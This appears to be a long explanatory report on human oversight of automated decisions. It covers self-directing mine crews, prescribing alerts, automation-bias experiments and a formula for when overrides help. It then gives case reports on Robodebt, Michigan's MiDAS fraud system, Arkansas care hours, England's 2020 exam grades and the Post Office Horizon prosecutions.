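The trial began that December in one of the mine's three sections. *Review of Recent Research on Organizational and Behavioral Factors*, Peters's survey of safety research for the US Bureau of Mines, reports that it started with 27 volunteers, nine to a shift. *Quality of Work Projects in the 1980's* (Goodman, 1980) describes what changed. Each crew took over decisions about daily production from its foreman, whose main job was now safety. The men learned one another's jobs and swapped them without the bidding that the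 union contract normally required. The company paid them all the crew's top rate and trained them in roof control, ventilation and safety law. The section tried to settle any grievance first, and unresolved cases went to a joint committee of union and management, then through the usual union procedure.

The Rushton experiment was a weaker test than a randomised trial. The miners had volunteered, and volunteers may be keener or more careful than other miners. The evaluators could compare the section with its own past and with the mine's other two sections, but those two sections had different men, machinery and rock.

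Inspectors' records were more useful than accident figures for judging whether the self-directing section had become safer, because it had few accidents even before the trial. In the first year, federal safety violations fell by 7% in that section and rose by 121% and 250% in the other two. State inspectors also found fewer violations in the self-directing section at first, but the difference later disappeared. Inspectors gave it better overall safety ratings too, although one of the ordinary sections had nearly matched it by late 1976. Even managers who had little enthusiasm for the experiment thought safety practices had improved.

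The miners' new freedom may not have caused the improvement. They had also received extra training and learned at regular meetings how well they were doing on safety. Their foremen no longer had to choose between safety and tonnage. Peters repeats the evaluation's warning that any of these changes could have been the cause.

Epple, Fidler and Goodman (1977), in *Estimating Economic Consequences in Organizational Effectiveness Experiments*, compared the section's output in the 46 working weeks before the change with its output in the 46 after. Raw tonnage would have been misleading, because a bad roof reduces output however the work is organised. They therefore estimated how output depended on the roof, the roadway, crew size, working time and other conditions, then predicted what the section would have produced under the old organisation. Its actual output was not significantly different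 from that prediction.

Epple and colleagues thought one year was too short to judge the results, and Goodman later reported slight productivity gains over three years. The company therefore gained little coal when it stopped foremen from directing production, but it lost no measurable output. According to Peters, the higher wages cost the company at most $324 a week.

### The vote against extending it

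The local union had approved the trial by only 25 votes to 21. Brossard (1982), in *La stratégie syndicale face aux groupes semi-autonomes de production*, used the published evaluation to trace what happened next. Miners in the other sections soon complained that they earned less for similar work. Maintenance workers, who had to go into the self-directing section, didn't think its crews worked any better than the other crews.

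When demand for coal rose, the company opened another section and organised it in the same way. The union's representatives objected that they were discussing only the details of a decision already made. The members approved it by 25 to 6, but 17 of the 31 people at the meeting already belonged to the teams. Few other miners volunteered for the new section, so the company had to hire from outside. The teams now had 54 members, over a third of the workforce.

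They had also begun to deal with management directly. One crew bypassed the joint committee and the union and asked management to transfer a foreman and a miner who was blocking job rotation. The national union's safety official, at first one of the scheme's strongest supporters, now accused the company of trying to break the union or at least divide it. The local union demanded that the company extend the scheme to the whole mine or end it.

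The company's president said the mine could not afford to pay everyone the top rate straight away. A joint committee then spent months on a compromise. Every miner would get the top rate but might lose it after 90 days if he could not show he had acquired more skills, and grievances would go through the normal union procedure. Union leaders recommended the plan, but nobody on their side defended it very vigorously, and opponents dominated the meeting before the vote. The miners rejected it by 79 to 75 in a secret ballot.

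Brossard believes nearly all the team members, who had tried the new arrangement, voted to keep it. If so, only about 20 of the roughly 100 other voters joined them. About 25 of these other voters had reason to distrust the company, having been through the strike for union recognition seven years earlier.

Management tried to extend the scheme anyway, this time within the union contract. The mine had no strikes over its own affairs between the start of the trial and the vote, but it had six in the following 18 months. After a 77-day strike ended badly for the union, it withdrew from the committee planning the extension. Two years after the vote, the whole mine was back to the old way of organising work.

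Most similar projects ended too. Goodman examined American projects that had started at least five years earlier and found that at least three-quarters were no longer working, including every one in a unionised workplace. Productivity had risen at first in about half of the projects, and satisfaction and attendance had usually improved. Some projects collapsed when the manager who had backed them left. In others, new recruits were not trained in the method, or workers found responsibility less attractive over time when it brought no extra pay.

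The Rushton experiment suggests that an employer can deliberately restore workers' discretion, but that piloting the change with one group can turn the rest of the workforce against it. Paying the top rate helped recruit the first 27 volunteers but made everyone else harder to win over. Starting with the whole mine might have avoided the resentment, but it would have removed the comparison that made the trial informative. Goodman recommended slower change, over five to ten years, beginning only after the whole company and union had committed to it.

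### A computer that blocked prescriptions

Hospitals can test the opposite change by programming their ordering systems to refuse a doctor's prescription. The drug warfarin prevents blood clots, but the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors should usually avoid giving a patient both, though they sometimes have a good reason to do it and can monitor the patient's blood closely.

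*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom et al., 2010) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to two groups. If a clinician in the first group tried to order one of two interacting drugs for a patient already on the other, the computer blocked the order, leaving only a limited way to override the block. The second group worked under the hospitals' usual practice. Success meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

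| | Near-absolute block | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Times a clinician triggered the rule | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients whose treatment the block delayed | 4 | – |

The block clearly changed what clinicians did. It also delayed the antibiotic for two patients who needed it immediately and delayed warfarin for two others. The researchers therefore ended the trial early, after about six months.

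Four harmful delays in 194 alerts is about 2%. The block stopped many risky orders, but the trial counted orders and not bleeding, so nobody can say whether the block prevented more harm than it caused. The harm it did cause was easy to trace to the computer. A doctor who ordered both drugs and caused a bleed would at least have been able to weigh the risk for that patient.

### Alerts that doctors can dismiss

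A softer alert leaves the decision with the doctor, who may ignore it. In a companion trial, *Randomized Clinical Trial of a Customized Electronic Alert Requiring an Affirmative Response* (2010), Strom and colleagues tested a warning about combining warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group had to respond to a specially designed message, and the other saw a standard commercial warning that needed no response. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the new alerts and 28% of the standard ones, so the new alert was no more effective.

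Other alerts have worked better. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health reported a benefit there too. Besides the blocked warfarin orders, the exceptions included one hospital where infections after heart surgery rose when an alert encouraged doctors to stop preventive antibiotics sooner. Samal and colleagues (2024) tested an alert in a randomised trial. It recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure, and doctors were free to reject it. After six months, systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) had fallen by about 3 points more in the alert group than in the comparison group, a modest gain.

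*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of an alert for the same condition, found that doctors overrode more than half of the alerts. Their reasons were mostly sensible, such as wanting to measure the blood pressure again or talk to the patient first. Some accepted the recommended drug on the screen but then changed their minds, and doctors signed only about a third of the orders the alert had filled in.

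A hospital therefore cannot tell from a high override rate whether its doctors are careless or its alerts are poor. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, asked reviewers to judge a sample of overrides, and they considered 53% appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy warnings and only 12% for advice on adjusting doses to kidney function. If a hospital wants to use a hard block at all, kidney dosing looks like a better candidate than allergies, where a block would mostly stop doctors who were right.

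### Letting people adjust a forecast

Some people refuse to use an algorithm if they can't change its answer. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were less willing to rely on a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, even when they saw it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made a similar mistake.

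The same researchers then tried giving people some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), participants predicted school pupils' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and earned more for accurate forecasts. The researchers offered them a model and told them it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

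A later experiment in the paper varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. About 70% chose the model whether the limit was ten percentiles, five or two, compared with under half of those who could make no change. Participants who could adjust forecasts also did better overall, mainly because more of them used the model; people's changes to such forecasts often make them slightly worse.

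Letting people adjust the forecast by two points satisfied them about as well as letting them adjust it by ten. This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to use a good model, but less encouraging as evidence about discretion, because a two-point adjustment hardly restores a choice when the forecast typically misses by 17. An agency could give its staff an override that changes almost nothing and find that their objections fade.

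### Deferring to the machine

People can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other information shows that it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer that pointed out events needing a response, but it occasionally missed one or gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the gauges were always right.

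Students who relied on the computer missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while those working without a computer missed 3% of the same events. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Professionals are susceptible too, although they have more experience and more at stake than students in a simulator. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious 50 breast X-rays looked. Each X-ray came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested, but some of these suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists got 80% of the grades right and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 46%, so experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists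 got more than half of the grades wrong.

### When an override improves results

Whether an override helps depends on how often the system is wrong, what share of its errors people catch, and what share of its correct outputs they overrule. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. If staff correct 40% of the errors but also overrule 3% of the 900 correct decisions, they remove 40 errors and add 27. The total falls from 100 to 87.

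With *e* for the system's error rate, *c* for the share of errors caught and *w* for the share of correct outputs wrongly overridden, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

and the override reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*.

| System's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Errors per 1,000 without override | Errors per 1,000 with override |
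|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 3% | 100 | 87 |
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 100 | 105 |
| 2% | 40% | 3% | 20 | 41 |
| 2% | 40% | 0.5% | 20 | 17 |

Staff whose overrides improve a mediocre system can make a good one worse by behaving in the same way. When the system has a 10% error rate, overrides do more good than harm only if staff overrule less than about 4.4% of its correct outputs. That limit falls to 0.8% at a 2% error rate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

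The same formula applies to the mammography results. The very experienced radiologists caught 45.5% of the software's wrong suggestions and were wrong on 17.7% of its correct ones, so they would be more accurate than the software alone only if it was wrong more than 28% of the time. For the inexperienced group, the threshold is about 50%. These thresholds are rough, since people would probably pay more attention to a system they knew to be unreliable, and an error of one grade may not affect the patient's treatment.

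The calculation also gives all errors equal weight. If wrongly stopping a disabled person's benefit is five times as bad as wrongly paying someone else, an override that corrects 40 wrongful stops is worth having even if it adds 45 overpayments. Multiplying each side of the inequality by the harm of that kind of error accounts for this.

### Green's case against human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, mostly about government software. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others require an official to have discretion over the result, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the system and considers all the relevant information. Green argues that these policies depend on abilities that people mostly lack.

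An organisation can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having an official approve whatever the computer proposes. Officials with real discretion may still use it badly. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from pretrial risk scores, but when they do, they tend to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

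Green notes that none of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can lead people to trust it even when it is wrong. In one experiment that Green cites, showing people how a model worked made them less able to notice its mistakes. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

Green's second argument is that a government may feel safe using software it would otherwise have rejected if such policies let an official overrule it, and can blame the official when something goes wrong. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided that it did not determine the sentence. The court was satisfied partly because the judge would have passed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score can improve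 sentencing only by influencing it, so a score that changes nothing has no purpose.

The forecasting experiments make this second argument more plausible, because participants were content with an override that barely altered the outcome. Legislators and the public might also be reassured by an override that has little effect.

Green would make agencies justify a system before they use it. They would have to show that the software suits the decision and that any human oversight they rely on works, and get approval after public review. If a system is so inaccurate that officials would often need to override it, Green thinks the agency should improve or abandon it.

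That answer is persuasive for software that performs badly in all kinds of cases, but less persuasive for software that is accurate on average and performs badly only in cases that a person can recognise. Whether overriding such software helps depends on whether staff can tell when they have information that the system lacks. Suppose the system with a 2% error rate makes 15 of its 20 errors in 50 unusual cases, in which a caller mentions something that isn't in the records. If staff overrode it only in those cases, catching 40% of the errors there and spoiling 10% of the correct decisions, the total would fall from 20 errors to about 17 or 18. If they overrode it at the same rates in all cases, the total would rise to 110.

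### Judges, doctors and college advisors

Three works published in 2025 address this, with differing results. Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which randomised whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions on cash bail. Following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw it. In this county at least, the judge's departures from the algorithm therefore did not do the damage that Green's argument would suggest.

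*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a less reassuring result. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its answers, and were free to ignore the advice.

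In the college study, *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that people were using knowledge the software lacked. They re-examined a trial at Georgia State University that began with students who entered in 2016. The trial assigned 520 students to specially trained advisors, who had software that flagged students at risk, and 517 to ordinary advisors. After four years the first group's grade average was 0.16 points higher, and after six years its graduation rate was 7% higher.

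Five advisors worked with the first group during the trial, usually three at a time. They recorded 5,269 meetings, about ten per student, and chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a timetable or sending a student to career counselling. Schechtman and colleagues compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm but received different interventions. If the advisors had based their choices on something useful they learned in conversation, those choices should correlate with how the students later did, even after controlling for the algorithm's data.

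Five of the interventions passed this test. On that basis, Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two out of three of the advisors' interventions were "plausibly" targeted with expertise. The advisors' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that a student database would not contain.

The test makes expert targeting plausible but doesn't prove it, because an intervention that helped every student equally would also pass, even if advisors handed it out at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind cannot establish expert targeting by themselves. With 20 interventions and the usual 5% threshold, about one could pass by chance. The trial also randomised a whole package of advisors, software and regular reviews, so it can't isolate the effect of discretion. Because the software's past risk scores were unavailable, the study could not examine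 whether advisors were right when they disagreed with the software.

### Training, time and authority to disagree

These results suggest training in the work itself may matter more than training in AI. The doctors in Pakistan had learned about chatbots and still followed bad advice, while the most experienced radiologists caught over twice as many errors as beginners. Allegheny's call workers had screened reports before their tool existed. This is a problem for agencies that automate routine cases, since new staff will have fewer chances to learn the job without the software.

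People also need time to find information the system lacks. An advisor who has met a student ten times has had more of that time than an officer judging a face match on a busy street. Snyder and colleagues, cited by Schechtman and colleagues, found that people rely on algorithms more when they have to decide quickly. An employer that introduces software to speed up decisions may take away the time staff need to check them.

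A formal right to disagree with the software is of little use if people feel pressure not to exercise it, as some of Allegheny's call workers did. Accountability can help, depending on what the employer holds people accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But an official who is accountable only for departing from the software has a reason to agree with it.

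All this costs money, and the benefits may not be repeated elsewhere. The advising trial ran at eleven institutions but significantly improved students' results only at Georgia State. Other universities could install the same software more easily than they could hire and keep advisors like those five.

An agency can meet Green's demand for evidence by measuring both the errors its staff catch and the correct outputs they wrongly change. It could mix cases with known answers into the normal workload, attach a deliberately wrong recommendation to some of them, and correct any errors before they affected anyone. If staff caught few of the planted errors, the agency could give them more time or better information and test them again before relying on their judgement as a safeguard.

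## Case reports: automated public decisions that were withdrawn

By planting known errors in its own workload, an agency can learn how its system fails before the system harms anyone. In five cases, members of the public discovered the failures first, through a debt notice, an accusation of fraud, a cut in home care, a bad exam grade or a prosecution. The records of these cases are unusually full because courts, auditors and public inquiries later made officials hand over documents and explain themselves.

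### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, bases each payment on what a person earned that fortnight, but the tax office's income figures cover longer periods. Compliance officers used to investigate mismatches between the two and could ask employers for payslips. In about July 2015, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, began to automate this work under what became known as the Robodebt scheme.

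In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach describes how the Robodebt software spread a person's taxable income evenly over a period and compared the amount for each part of that period with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, the person had to explain the gap, and the department raised a debt if the explanation was missing or inadequate. Its officers no longer had to decide whether the person had earned the money while receiving benefits.

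Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other 13.

1. The year's income is 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000.
2. The software divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight.
3. The claimant truthfully reported earning nothing in the 13 fortnights on benefit, so A$13,000 now looks like undeclared income.
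4. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of such rules), an income of A$1,000 would cut it to A$50. The supposed overpayment is A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all.

The annual total is correct, but its timing is wrong. Averaging also understates income in the first half of the year by A$13,000, but that doesn't help the claimant, who was not receiving benefits then. An official applying the 1988 American verification rule, which covers when a person had the money, should have caught the mistake.

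Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who later analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours and students' work follows an academic year that doesn't match the tax year. According to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he warned about averaging in 2017 but thought then that officials could not possibly be doing it.

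*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. A former waiter might therefore need five-year-old payslips from a café that had closed. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by reducing later benefits and taking tax refunds.

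Officials could have known from the start that averaging income was unlawful. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that it might not comply with the legislation, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said the law would need to change. By March, the proposal for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

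People could appeal to a tribunal, and its members repeatedly rejected income averaging. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept pursuing the others. According to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), tribunal members corrected 0.05% of robodebt errors. The paper argues that this kind of review failed because the government "gamed it". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several inquiries by oversight agencies also failed to stop the scheme.

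Court cases ended the practice of raising debts from averaged income. Victoria Legal Aid took Deanna Amato's case to the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated this way. It stopped raising such debts that month, after a correction lag of four years and four months. The concession also put the burden of proof back on the department, whose staff again needed evidence of what a person had earned and when.

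### The second Robodebt settlement

The government began repaying the money in 2020. In 2021 the court approved a class action settlement of about another A$112 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, this was paid to claimants in 2022.

A Royal Commission then sat from August 2022 to July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. According to SBS, she thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and recommended higher benefit rates instead.

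The inquiry made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class used them to challenge the 2021 settlement, alleging that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. The government settled again in September 2025. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved payments of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million was compensation and the rest legal and administrative costs.

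The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, fewer than a third of the people the government had pursued. Those who repaid an unlawful debt can generally take A$1,750 without proving further loss. They can also ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. If a robodebt contributed to someone's death, people close to that person can claim for their own illness. The scheme began in 2015, and the last payments are due by the end of July 2028.

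The extent of reform is less clear. The Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice* reports that the minister told parliament in September 2025 that the government had made significant progress on the Commission's recommendations. A critic quoted in the Mansfield Courier replied that many were still waiting for action, and that the National Anti-Corruption Commission was still investigating six people.

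### Fraud findings without an investigator in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases. The state wanted to work more efficiently, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024). When claimants' and employers' reports differed, the software could record a finding of fraud and add a heavy penalty before any employee had looked at the file. Fraud means deliberate deceit, so the agency's staff no longer decided whether somebody had lied or made a mistake.

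Northern Express (2025) describes one such mistake. A claimant named Martin was paid every two weeks for a part-time job but had to report her income weekly, so she divided each payment by two. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. MiDAS classed the difference as fraud, and Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name. This time the claimant had done the averaging, and the computer had the more exact figures. An employee could probably have resolved the discrepancy with one phone call.

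By August 2015 the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and the state's first review found an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). That rate applies only to findings that no human had reviewed, not to all 50,000 cases, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The same article reports that the state had by then confirmed more than 20,000 false findings and still had others to check.

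The state auditor had separately found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, as Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports. The state's own review, which did not depend on who had appealed, produced nearly the same figure. Without that review, the appeals would be weak evidence, because innocent people are probably more likely to appeal. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so many could not appeal in time.

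Claimants and their lawyers exposed the false findings. In August 2015, after 22 months, the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases by itself. By then it faced a lawsuit backed by the United Auto Workers and the Sugar Law Center, which it settled in early 2017, agreeing to review old findings. Under Michigan's current unemployment law, a discrepancy found by a computer is not enough to establish fraud, and an employee must examine the facts and decide independently whether the claimant acted wilfully. Of the five cases, this one most clearly returned a specific judgement to staff.

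Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman and others filed a second lawsuit in 2015, seeking damages because the state had seized wages and tax refunds without due process. The case ended in a US$20 million settlement after seven years of litigation (Michigan Attorney General, 2022). The state settled only after its supreme court ruled in the summer of 2022 that the plaintiffs could receive money (Michigan Public, 2022).

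A court gave the settlement preliminary approval in January 2023, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval* (2023), and final approval a year later. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state had by then acknowledged failing to have a person check the computer's conclusions.

Many people got nothing from the settlement. According to the AI Incident Database, claimants qualified only if they had received a fraud finding from MiDAS between October 2013 and August 2015 and the state had seized their money on or after 9 March 2015. That March date was six months before Bauserman sued, the furthest back a claim against the state could reach. People whose tax refunds the agency had taken in 2014 were therefore too late, often without having known they had grounds to sue. The agency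 had also run MiDAS on claims from up to six years earlier. In InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, the plaintiffs' lawyer Jennifer Lord worried that these claimants might have no remedy.

### Hours of care in Arkansas

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with low incomes, to pay for carers who help disabled and elderly people at home. For years a nurse visited each applicant, asked roughly 30 questions and decided how many hours of help to give. In 2013 the state replaced this list with one of more than 280 questions, but nurses still decided the hours.

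In January 2016, Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of care each person received. *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide for people in the programme, explains that nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm used the answers to put each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Nurses could no longer add hours when they saw that someone needed more.

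About 47% of the people in the programme, roughly 4,000, lost hours of care. One was Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, bedridden and fed through a tube. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that her care fell from 46 to 35 hours a week. Her son worked during the day and relied on the carers to feed, wash and dress her.

The state could not show that the new hours were right, though some people may have been getting more help than they needed before the cuts. Senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. The department admitted losing the data it had used to set each group's hours. During a federal trial, the department's software and the founder of the grouping system produced different results for the same person.

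Legal Aid of Arkansas, a charity that represents poor people for free, exposed these problems through lawsuits and a public campaign. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had not properly explained the cuts to the people affected. Seven of them then sued in state court over how the department had adopted the algorithm. They said the switch had reduced their hours by 43% on average. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) summarises the state supreme court's ruling, which upheld a temporary ban on cutting their hours.

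The final ruling, in May 2018, concerned public notice. A state agency must tell the public what rule it is proposing. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says that the judge, Wendell Griffen, found that the notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change in how the state assessed people. He barred the department from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule properly. He did not rule that the hours were wrong or that software could not set them, so the department could try again.

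The department tried within days, with an emergency rule that legislators approved. Davis (2018), in *Judge*, reports that Griffen ordered the department to stop a second time and called its lawyers to a contempt hearing. Griffen found the department in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned that finding in 2019.

Going back to nurses' judgement was difficult because the federal government, which paid about 70% of the programme's cost, had approved it on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes a federal official who wrote that the government "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Kevin De Liban, the lead lawyer for Legal Aid, answered that no federal regulation required an algorithm and that nurses had used their discretion alongside an electronic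 assessment until 2016. Meanwhile, 870 applications were waiting.

The state stopped using the algorithm by the end of 2018, after about three years, and introduced another system in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who had fought the first algorithm, describes the replacement as simpler but still algorithmic. It classified 30% of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, instead of cutting hours.

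Only three people received compensation, and it was for cuts made under the replacement system. They had appealed immediately, which should have kept their care in place, but the department cut it anyway. States are normally immune from claims for lost benefits, so the three sued individual officials. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) gives the total as US$460,000, including legal costs. The roughly 4,000 people who lost hours in 2016 had no comparable way to claim compensation.

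The settlement also required the department to write clearer notices, allow more time to appeal and stop cutting care during an appeal. These changes applied to everyone in the programme, by then about 11,000 people. They could again object before they lost their help, but nurses did not get back the power to set the hours of care.

### England's exam grades in August 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. Teachers tend to estimate grades optimistically, and the education secretary had directed Ofqual to keep national results broadly in line with earlier years. Ofqual therefore built a statistical model to standardise the grades.

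Pearson's *Understanding how grades will be awarded in summer 2020* (2020) lists the data used to calculate grades, in addition to teachers' own grades and rankings: national results in each subject, the school's recent results, and its students' results in earlier exams. In a large class, the calculation used the teacher's ranking but not the teacher's grades. Suppose 20 students take chemistry, and the school's record, adjusted for this year's group, predicts two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The students ranked first and second get the As. The student ranked third gets a B, even if the teacher is sure she would have earned an A.

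The method preserved the national average but disadvantaged students who did not resemble their school's previous students. A brilliant student at a school that had seldom produced top grades could hardly get one. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because the statistics were unreliable for so few students, and this favoured private schools, where small classes are more common. Before the results came out, Ofqual had assured schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* that the model would give the "fairest and most accurate results possible". Ofqual's later *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* discussed these outliers, whom the model had misjudged.

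Students got their A-level results, which decide university places, on Thursday 13 August. They knew or soon learned the grades their teachers had recommended, and protested that weekend. Scotland had abandoned a similar method two days before England's results. On Monday 17 August the government gave way and replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' grades, except where the calculated grade was higher. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, said in a Department for Education statement that there was too much unfairness for an appeals process to resolve. The government also said it would lift its temporary limits on university numbers.

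The correction lag was four days, and teachers regained the power to decide grades as well as rankings. Their grades were on average about half a grade higher than results in earlier years, according to Teaching Times' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020*, so Ofqual had been right to expect inflation. Students who had taken exams in 2019 now competed for some of the same places and jobs with people who had been graded more generously. Ofqual later proposed, in *How GCSE, AS and A level grades should be awarded*, that teachers decide grades in 2021 as well, and exams returned in 2022.

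### Horizon and the computer that was always right

Sub-postmasters run local post offices in Britain under contract, and for years the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. From 1999 it introduced Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, which calculated how much cash each branch should have. If a branch had less, the sub-postmaster could not dispute the figure in the system. She had to make up the difference, accept it as a debt or sign accounts she believed were wrong. The Post Office prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself, and some went to prison for shortfalls that existed only in the software.

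Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on computer records to show that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had complained that prosecutions might fail on this technical requirement. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament agreed in 1999. Once the repeal took effect, courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the rule as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

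The law allowed a sub-postmaster to rebut the presumption that the computer was working properly, but she could seldom do so. She could testify that she had counted the cash and taken nothing, but this did not identify a fault in the software. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records that might have identified one. To get them, she had to explain what she was looking for, which was almost impossible without having seen them.

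Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions based on Horizon between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions of sub-postmasters in the previous eleven years. The rise from about eight a year to more than fifty should have made somebody question whether so many sub-postmasters had started stealing.

The presumption was one of several causes. The Post Office also failed to disclose known faults, and many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison. Section 69 might not have prevented every conviction, because courts had often accepted a brief assurance from a witness who knew the computer only as a user. But it would have required the Post Office to give some evidence of Horizon's reliability in each case, and defence lawyers could have questioned whoever gave it.

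Sub-postmasters who found one another, and journalists who believed them, exposed the faults in Horizon. More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that errors in the system could have caused shortfalls in their accounts. The Court of Appeal began overturning convictions in groups in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. The statute cleared people's names but did not change the rule of evidence.

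### The presumption in 2026

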